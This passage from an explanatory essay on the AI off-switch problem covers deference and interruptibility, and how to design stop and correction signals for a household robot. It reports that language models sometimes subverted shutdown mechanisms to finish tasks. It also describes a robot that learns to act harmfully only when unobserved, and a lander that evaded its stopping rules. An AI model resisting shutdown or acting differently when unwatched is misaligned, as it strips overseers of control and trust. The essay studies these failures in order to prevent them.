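| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because the average there is −1, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, which earns the pair 1.0 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A user who gets a question can then infer that the code is modern.

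The better strategy also changes what anyone could learn from the log. A user on version 2.0 loses 1 point whenever the assistant runs legacy code but never gets the chance to refuse, so a learner that studied only the refusals would find no objection to legacy code.

An assistant may ask fewer questions when the user is better informed. In an example from Garber and colleagues with three versions, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number gets a question every time. When the user can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information, or allowing it to send more messages, can also make it ask less often. But if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can report everything it has seen, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. In the file example, the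 assistant can say in one word which type of code it has and then wait. The user can then approve exactly the two compatible cases, and the average rises to 2.0.

The model assumes that people answer without error or effort, that the game lasts one round and that both sides have the same payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also note that the payoff may leave out some of what people care about, so a strategy that maximises it by avoiding the human may still be undesirable.

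### Preferences as messages

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model how the robot forms them in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's preferences, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. They again find that deferring to a faultless human is never a mistake, and that a robot will defer to an error-prone human only if the robot is uncertain.

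The researchers compared four ways of learning from the message in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. The three methods that kept a range of possible preferences sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. The single-estimate result follows from the mathematics, since that robot treats every disagreement as the human's error, but it is still a useful warning because many current reward models output one number with no measure of uncertainty.

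If asking a human takes any effort at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even if the human is faultless. An uncertain robot also won't defer when the effort outweighs the expected benefit. At 95 per cent confidence, waiting for a faultless owner gains only 0.1 points over acting, so a question that takes up 0.2 points' worth of the owner's time isn't worth asking. Benavoli and colleagues treat every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. That is a strong reading, since a robot may act without asking and still stop when someone presses the button.

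A later paper by the same researchers, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), describes another problem with how developers collect preferences. Suppose the owner can't say whether a quiet route is better than a fast one, but the app requires an answer, so the owner picks one today and the other tomorrow. The robot takes the inconsistent choices as a sign that the owner is unreliable, which lowers the value of waiting for the owner's decisions. Letting the owner answer "I can't compare these" would prevent this mistake.

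The same paper gives the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, which means that the robot compares plans first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No task can then justify evading a stop, whereas if obeying were worth 100 points, a task worth 101 would outweigh it. The priority applies only when the human has asked for a shutdown, so the robot gains nothing by switching itself off unprompted. The paper cites experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Specifying this priority doesn't ensure that training produces a system that follows it, and the researchers say that such a preference is hard to learn from data.

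### Keeping interruptions out of what the system learns

In all of these versions, the system heeds a stop because the stop is evidence about the reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead assume that the reward is already right and design the learning so that interruptions don't bias what the system learns. A system is *safely interruptible* if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

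Suppose the cleaning robot can use a dock in the garden, worth 6, or one in the kitchen, worth 5. On half of all days the owner halts it on the way to the garden, and the run earns nothing. Whether the robot learns to avoid the garden depends on how it estimates the value of setting off in that direction. Two standard algorithms update their estimates towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

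Here $r$ is the reward for the current step, $s'$ is the next state and $Q$ is the estimated value of an action. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a halt forced by the owner. Its estimate for the garden trip is therefore 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the robot switches to the kitchen, where nobody stops it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the robot did. Its estimate for the trip stays at 6, and the robot sets off for the garden each day whether or not the owner will halt it.

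Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the proof requires a limit on how often interruptions occur, because the agent must act uninterrupted often enough to learn what the interrupted behavior is worth. The training code must also record a halt as a forced action, not as the end of the run.

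The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes Q-learning's behaviour as a kind of ignorance, because the algorithm plans as if it will always act optimally in the future. This removes the incentive to disable the shutdown button, but the robot also doesn't prepare for being shut down. For example, it may choose a route across the top of the stairs without considering that it would block the way if someone stopped it there.

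The larger drawback is that the learner loses the information in the stop. If the owner halts the robot because the phone rings, the robot is right to learn nothing. But suppose the owner halts it because the path to the garden dock crosses newly planted seedlings, which the reward leaves out. If the robot learns nothing from the stop, it will head for the seedlings every day, and the owner will have to stop it each time. According to *Interruptibility*, a wiki page last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, the idea is roughly to update after an interruption as if the system had received exactly the reward it expected. The prediction error is then zero, so the estimate doesn't change. A safely interruptible learner would therefore have learned nothing from the stop that, in the earlier example, made a learner almost certain that the owner minds being approached.

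Ignoring shutdown signals makes sense when the reward is trustworthy and people interrupt for reasons unrelated to it. But when the engineer is still trying to learn the reward, ignoring the signals discards evidence about what it should be.

### What a penalty for being stopped rewards

Penalizing the system for each stop uses the stop as feedback, but it can teach the system to avoid being stopped instead of avoiding the harm. Suppose a guest is asleep in the chair. Docking is worth 6 points by the direct route and 5 by the slower wall route. The direct route passes close to the guest, which is worth −8 to the owner. The robot's reward leaves this out but includes a penalty of 10 for each stop. An owner who is watching stops the robot on the direct route 90 per cent of the time, before it reaches the guest.

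| Plan | Chance of a stop | Average score in training | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route while the owner watches | 90% | −8.4 | −0.2 |
| Wall route | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Direct route after the owner has left the room | 0% | 6 | −2 |

The robot scores best by waiting until the owner leaves and then disturbing the guest. Raising the penalty to 100 doesn't help, because nobody stops the robot when it follows this plan. A larger penalty only increases the incentive to avoid being seen. Training will favour this plan even if the robot has no concept of being watched, as long as it can detect something that goes with the owner's absence, such as the lights being off. The simulated lander that hovered to escape its stopping rules similarly avoided being stopped without doing its task.

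Removing the penalty for shutdown doesn't always remove the incentive to avoid it, because a halted system can still lose its future reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) bases an impossibility result on this for systems that only maximise expected reward. In its setting, a system that is off receives zero reward forever, while some catastrophic states still give a positive reward because the designers' measure doesn't count them as bad.

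If the robot instead infers from the stop that passing close to the guest is bad, it deducts points for doing so whether or not the owner is in the room. With the correct deduction of 8, sneaking past the guest scores −2 and the wall route scores 5. This is a reason to use stops to estimate what the owner values, separately from halting the robot, but it works only if the robot attributes the stop to the guest. A robot that attributes it to the owner's presence will learn the same lesson as the penalised robot.

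The inference also depends on the robot not choosing which runs the owner sees. If the robot takes the direct route only when the owner is out, it will still disturb the guest's sleep, but every run the owner watches will be good. A learner that counts the owner's silence as approval will then grow more confident in the robot each day.

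## Designing the oversight signal

A learner can use only what somebody recorded, so the first step in designing a feedback scheme is to decide what to log. Most of the fields below are easy to record at the moment of a stop but hard to reconstruct later.

| What to record | Why the learner needs it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The planned continuation | It is the option the owner turned down | Storage, and simulation if the robot plans one move at a time |
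| When the owner pressed, and when the robot came to rest | To allow for reaction time and braking | Synchronised clocks |
| Whether the owner was watching, on every run | To decide which silences count | Some monitoring of people at home |
| A reason | To separate causes that lead to the same stop | A few seconds of the owner's time |
| Which other kinds of feedback were on offer | To interpret the choice to stop | Almost nothing |

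### What each record is worth

The learner needs the planned continuation to compare with the halt, but many policies choose one move at a time and have no plan to save. An engineer can save the robot's position and run the policy forward in a simulator, but a policy that acts partly at random may take a different route there. Suppose the robot takes the direct route 60 per cent of the time and the wall route 40 per cent, and the owner stops it on the bare floor as it heads for the chair. If a single simulated run takes the wall route, the learner will infer that $w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$, which is false for the owner's actual weights. Averaging over many runs gives $1.8\,w_{\text{carpet}} + 1.2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$, which is true for them. If the app showed the owner a planned route, saving that route is better still, because the owner reacted to it.

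The log needs to record both when the owner pressed the button and when the robot stopped, because the robot may keep rolling after the press. If it rolls onto the carpet while braking, a learner that uses only the stopping time will treat the move onto the carpet as something the owner had already accepted.

Whether the owner was watching matters most on runs that nobody stopped, so recording this only at stops misses the cases where it would help. Recording when the live view was open is less accurate than pointing a camera at the owner, but it is less intrusive and easier to accept.

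Asking owners why they stopped the robot can help a learner distinguish between motives that lead to the same stop. The two owners discussed earlier would both halt the direct route at its start, one because of the carpet and the other because of the approach to the chair. From the stop alone, a learner assigns each owner a probability of 50 per cent. If owners pick the right reason from a two-item menu 90 per cent of the time, an answer of "too close" raises the probability of the second owner to 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of the time they tap the top item without reading, and "too close" is at the top, the probability rises only to 72 per cent. The app should therefore vary the order of the items and record it. It should also ask for a reason only after the robot has halted.

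Reasons can also reveal that the robot doesn't measure something the owner cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this problem with simulated people who taught a robot arm to pass close to a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright. One learner measured only the distance to the goal, so it interpreted every correction as being about that distance. A neural network that learned from the raw positions had less regret on the laptop and cup tasks. When the robot measured everything relevant, learners with ready-made features did as well as the network or better. A reason such as "you nearly hit the vase" lets an engineer add the missing feature and keep the advantage of a short list of features.

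*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence on collecting reasons. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and trained a policy on each learned reward. Descriptions, which score a group of similar situations instead of a single run, generally gave the best results and held up well when the researchers added errors. But each description contained the average true reward for its group, and there were 10,000 groups. A person who says "too close" names a feature and suggests whether it should raise or lower the reward, but doesn't give a number. The experiment therefore supports feedback that applies beyond one run, but can't show how much a short spoken or written reason would add.

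### What to pair with a stop

Stops show which plans are unacceptable, so the other feedback has to help the learner choose among the acceptable ones.

A correction shows the robot what to do instead, and it is especially useful for teaching the robot how much carpet matters relative to closeness to people. However, it takes the owner time to draw a route. The app should let the owner redraw the route from its original start, even if the robot halted halfway, so that the correction also covers the earlier steps.

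A demonstration also gives evidence about the value of docking, but it takes the most effort, and its usefulness depends on the owner's skill with the controls.

An owner can compare two plans they would allow in only a few seconds. Suppose the learner can't tell whether the owner dislikes carpet (−1 a tile) or likes having it swept (+1). Neither kind of owner has much reason to stop the detour behind the chair, so at $\beta = 1$, asking whether to stop it yields 0.06 bits. Asking the owner to choose between the detour and the wall route yields 0.87 bits. However, someone has to generate both plans and be fairly sure that they are acceptable.

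### How well mixtures work

Jeon and colleagues give a small example in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer wrote a rough reward that worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted the same behaviour and produced bad motions in two test environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out the rest of the bad motions. The example shows that different kinds of feedback can complement each other, though the researchers constructed it to show this.

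Mehta and Losey compared different mixtures of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, with six inputs in each. Fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm two tasks, and two inputs of each kind led to less regret than six inputs of any one or two kinds. Part of the difference between the mixtures comes from timing, because the learner updated after each correction but received the demonstrations all at once. Fifteen real people also taught the arm with the full mixture and with three other methods. The full mixture gave the lowest average regret, but the other methods used different learning algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. Participants' ratings of how easy it was to give feedback didn't differ significantly between the methods.

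Metz and colleagues had less consistent results. They trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and averaged the models' predictions. For a simulated running robot, averaging worked as well as the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, even when the researchers gave less weight to uncertain models. Averaging separately trained models lets a poor one make the combined prediction worse. Mehta and Losey instead fitted each model to all the feedback together. That seems the better default, but the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

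Neither study included stops, but Larian and colleagues did when they combined demonstrations with one other kind of feedback at a time. With carefully chosen environments and queries, every pair reached near-zero regret in grids that weren't used for teaching. Demonstrations alone had also reached near-zero regret, so these results can't show that adding stops improved anything, though they suggest that demonstrations can supply the information that stops leave out. Regret was higher when the researchers drew the same amount of mixed feedback at random, so an engineer who mixes feedback still has to choose the situations in which to collect it.

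Larian and colleagues also report that their algorithm covered 100 per cent of the available constraints with every kind of feedback, including stops alone. They define that total as the constraints from all kinds pooled together, but they probably used a separate total for each kind. If stops had supplied the same constraints as demonstrations, the learner would have reached the same reward and regret with both, and in the lava grids it didn't. Full coverage of a separate total shows that the teacher has exhausted one kind of feedback, but that feedback may still not be enough.

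### When the owner stops but could have corrected

Once an app offers both a stop and a correction, the owner chooses between them, and that choice is further evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it *meta-choice*. They model it with the same exponential rule as before, applied to kinds of feedback:

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_j)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is one kind of feedback, $\bar r_i$ is the average reward the person can expect from using it, and $\beta_0$ measures how reliably they pick the better kind. The learner multiplies this probability by the usual probability of the specific stop or correction.

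Suppose a laundry basket blocks the wall route, so the owner can correct the direct route only by drawing the detour, which crosses four carpet tiles. One possible owner gives −1 for each tile and another gives −2. Both would rather stop the robot at the start than let it take the direct route, so the learner can infer almost nothing from a stop alone about which owner it has. But the first owner scores the detour 2 and would usually draw it, while the second scores it −2 and would usually stop the robot. With $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ both at 1, a learner that takes the unused correction into account becomes 88 per cent confident after a stop that it has the second owner.

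Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot can learn from a person's choice between stopping it and correcting it, using a simulated person and a grid with lava and a goal. In one layout, every available correction crossed lava, so the person usually stopped the robot, and the learner could be more confident that lava was bad. In the other, a correction was the better choice, and the learner inferred that reaching the goal mattered because the person hadn't just stopped the robot. In both layouts, the learner had less regret in new environments than one that ignored the choice, and the advantage grew with $\beta_0$, which measures how rationally the person chooses between types of feedback.

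The simulated person chose between kinds of feedback as the formula predicts. When Jeon and colleagues instead had the person choose at random while the learner assumed a deliberate choice, the learner's beliefs were far off and its regret was high. If the person was at least moderately deliberate, assuming the wrong $\beta_0$ (how deliberately the person chooses) distorted the learner's beliefs very little. The researchers therefore suggest dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for people who choose poorly.

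Real people may also choose whatever is convenient, which biases the inference in one direction. If the stop button is on the robot and drawing a route means finding a phone, the owner may count the effort of a correction as a loss of 3 points. In the laundry-basket example, the stop should then raise the probability of the second owner to only 58 per cent. A learner that ignores the effort still raises it to 88 per cent, and so infers a stronger dislike of carpet than the evidence supports. Jeon and colleagues note that their model can include effort, but someone has to measure it.

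The robot's competence can also affect whether people correct part of a motion or demonstrate the whole task. With two of the methods that Mehta and Losey tested, participants could do either, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

The cautious approach is to log which feedback options were available and how many steps each took, but not to learn from meta-choice until a calibration test supports it. The test for $\beta$ can be reused, with the kind of feedback as the choice being tested. Opening the same screen after every stop, with "redraw the route" as easy to reach as "close", would also reduce the influence of convenience on which kind of feedback people give.

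### One control or two

An engineer also has to decide whether the safety button should double as the training signal.

The case for a single button is that people shouldn't have to choose between controls in an emergency, such as when a robot is approaching a child. A single button also records the most serious failures, which the owner might not report separately.

The case for a separate teaching control is that people should feel free to stop a robot for any reason or none. A visitor may want to halt the robot without changing how it behaves for its owner. An owner might hesitate to press stop, knowing that every press also teaches the robot something. Separating the two functions also lets engineers keep the halting mechanism small enough to verify, as Carey recommends, and ensure that a faulty learner can't interfere with it. However, a second control costs money, and people have to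 learn to use it.

Suppose the owner halts one run in five for unrelated reasons, and the learner is given this rate but not the reason for any particular stop. The robot has crossed three carpet tiles and is heading for the chair, and the learner has to infer whether the owner minds being approached. With one button, the run yields an average of 0.40 bits of information about this. A learner that ignores the safety button and uses only a separate teaching control gets a less ambiguous signal, but it matches that figure only if the owner uses the control in about 80 per cent of the cases where they would have stopped the robot for approaching them, a rate few people are likely to sustain for long.

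A compromise is to have one physical button that always halts the robot, and to ask the person afterwards why they pressed it. The learner then interprets an explained stop according to the reason given, and an unexplained one as a mixture of possible causes. On average, this gives at least as much information as the button alone, provided that the learner models the answers correctly. Training should not penalize the robot for the press itself, since that would give it an incentive to avoid being stopped.

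This recommendation is based on reasoning, not a trial. Pronovost and colleagues, like Larian and colleagues, gave their simulated supervisors one stop signal with one purpose, so we can't tell from their experiments how real people would divide their presses between two controls.

### A plan for 200 human acts

The following plan is illustrative, and no experiment has tested this division. The robot measures five features, listed here with the owner's weights: carpet tiles (−1), steps near a person (−4), docking (6), tiles of the antique rug (0) and steps near the glass vase (−5). The learner doesn't know these weights. Letting a plan go ahead counts as one act, as does stopping it.

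| Part | Acts | Example | What an error-free owner's response shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in five layouts | 20 | Drives the robot along the wall to the dock | $w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$ |
| Corrections from varied starts | 50 | Sends it around the vase, over two extra carpet tiles | $w_{\text{vase}} \leq 2\,w_{\text{carpet}}$ |
| Stop-or-allow decisions, with a reason for each stop | 50 | Stops a bare-floor route with two steps near a person | $2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$ |
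| | | Allows one with a single such step | $w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$ |
| | | Allows the detour behind the chair | $4\,w_{\text{carpet}} + w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$ |
| Comparisons of two acceptable plans | 40 | Prefers the wall route to the detour | $w_{\text{carpet}} \leq 0$ |
| | | Prefers the hall to the second bedroom door | $4\,w_{\text{rug}} \geq 3\,w_{\text{carpet}}$ |
| Tests in layouts kept out of the teaching | 40 | Stop-or-allow decisions and comparisons | Whether the learner predicted the response |

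These seven example responses already constrain every weight substantially. On a scale where docking is worth 6, a step near a person must be worth between −6 and −3, and a carpet tile between −1.5 and 0. A step near the vase is at least twice as bad as a carpet tile, and a rug tile is at most three-quarters as bad as one. By contrast, if the owner used all 160 teaching acts to stop the direct route at its start, the learner would get only the constraint $3\,w_{\text{carpet}} + 2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$.

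Real owners make mistakes, so the plan needs far more than seven acts. The extra acts average out errors, narrow the ranges and give the owner chances to mention things the robot doesn't measure. Most stop-or-allow decisions should be about plans the app shows before the robot moves, which is safer and avoids guessing what a robot does after it is stopped.

If a demonstration takes three minutes, a correction one minute, a stop-or-allow decision 30 seconds and a comparison 15 seconds, the whole plan takes about two hours and 40 minutes, with the tests split evenly between decisions and comparisons. The 20 demonstrations take up an hour of that, but they still belong near the beginning, before the comparisons.

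The engineer should carry out half of each teaching part and then review the division. The thresholds below are examples too:

| Result after 80 teaching acts | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The range for the vase's weight hasn't narrowed | Move ten stop-or-allow decisions to corrections that start near the vase |
| The learner correctly and confidently predicted 23 of the 25 stop-or-allow decisions | Spend the remaining 25 on comparisons |
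| Five reasons mention something the robot doesn't measure | Pause, add the feature and collect corrections that involve it |
| The owner reverses three of ten repeated comparisons | Lower the assumed $\beta$ and choose pairs that differ more |
| The owner struggles with the remote control | Replace the last ten demonstrations with routes drawn on the map |

The 40 tests should come from several layouts and concern plans on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree. If the learner correctly predicts 36 of the 40 responses, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 76 and 97 per cent, or within a wider range if its errors tend to cluster by layout. Forty tests are therefore enough to detect a serious failure but not a small improvement. If the errors cluster in one layout, the engineer can use that layout for teaching but will then need a new one for testing.

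The engineer can also refit the reward with one part of the feedback left out, which takes none of the owner's time. If the test predictions stay the same without the 50 stop-or-allow decisions, those decisions added nothing about the measured features that the other feedback hadn't already provided, and the next owner could spend most of that time on corrections or comparisons. Before cutting the decisions, the engineer should read the owner's reasons for them, because a complaint about noise at night could be valuable even if none of the test plans involves noise.
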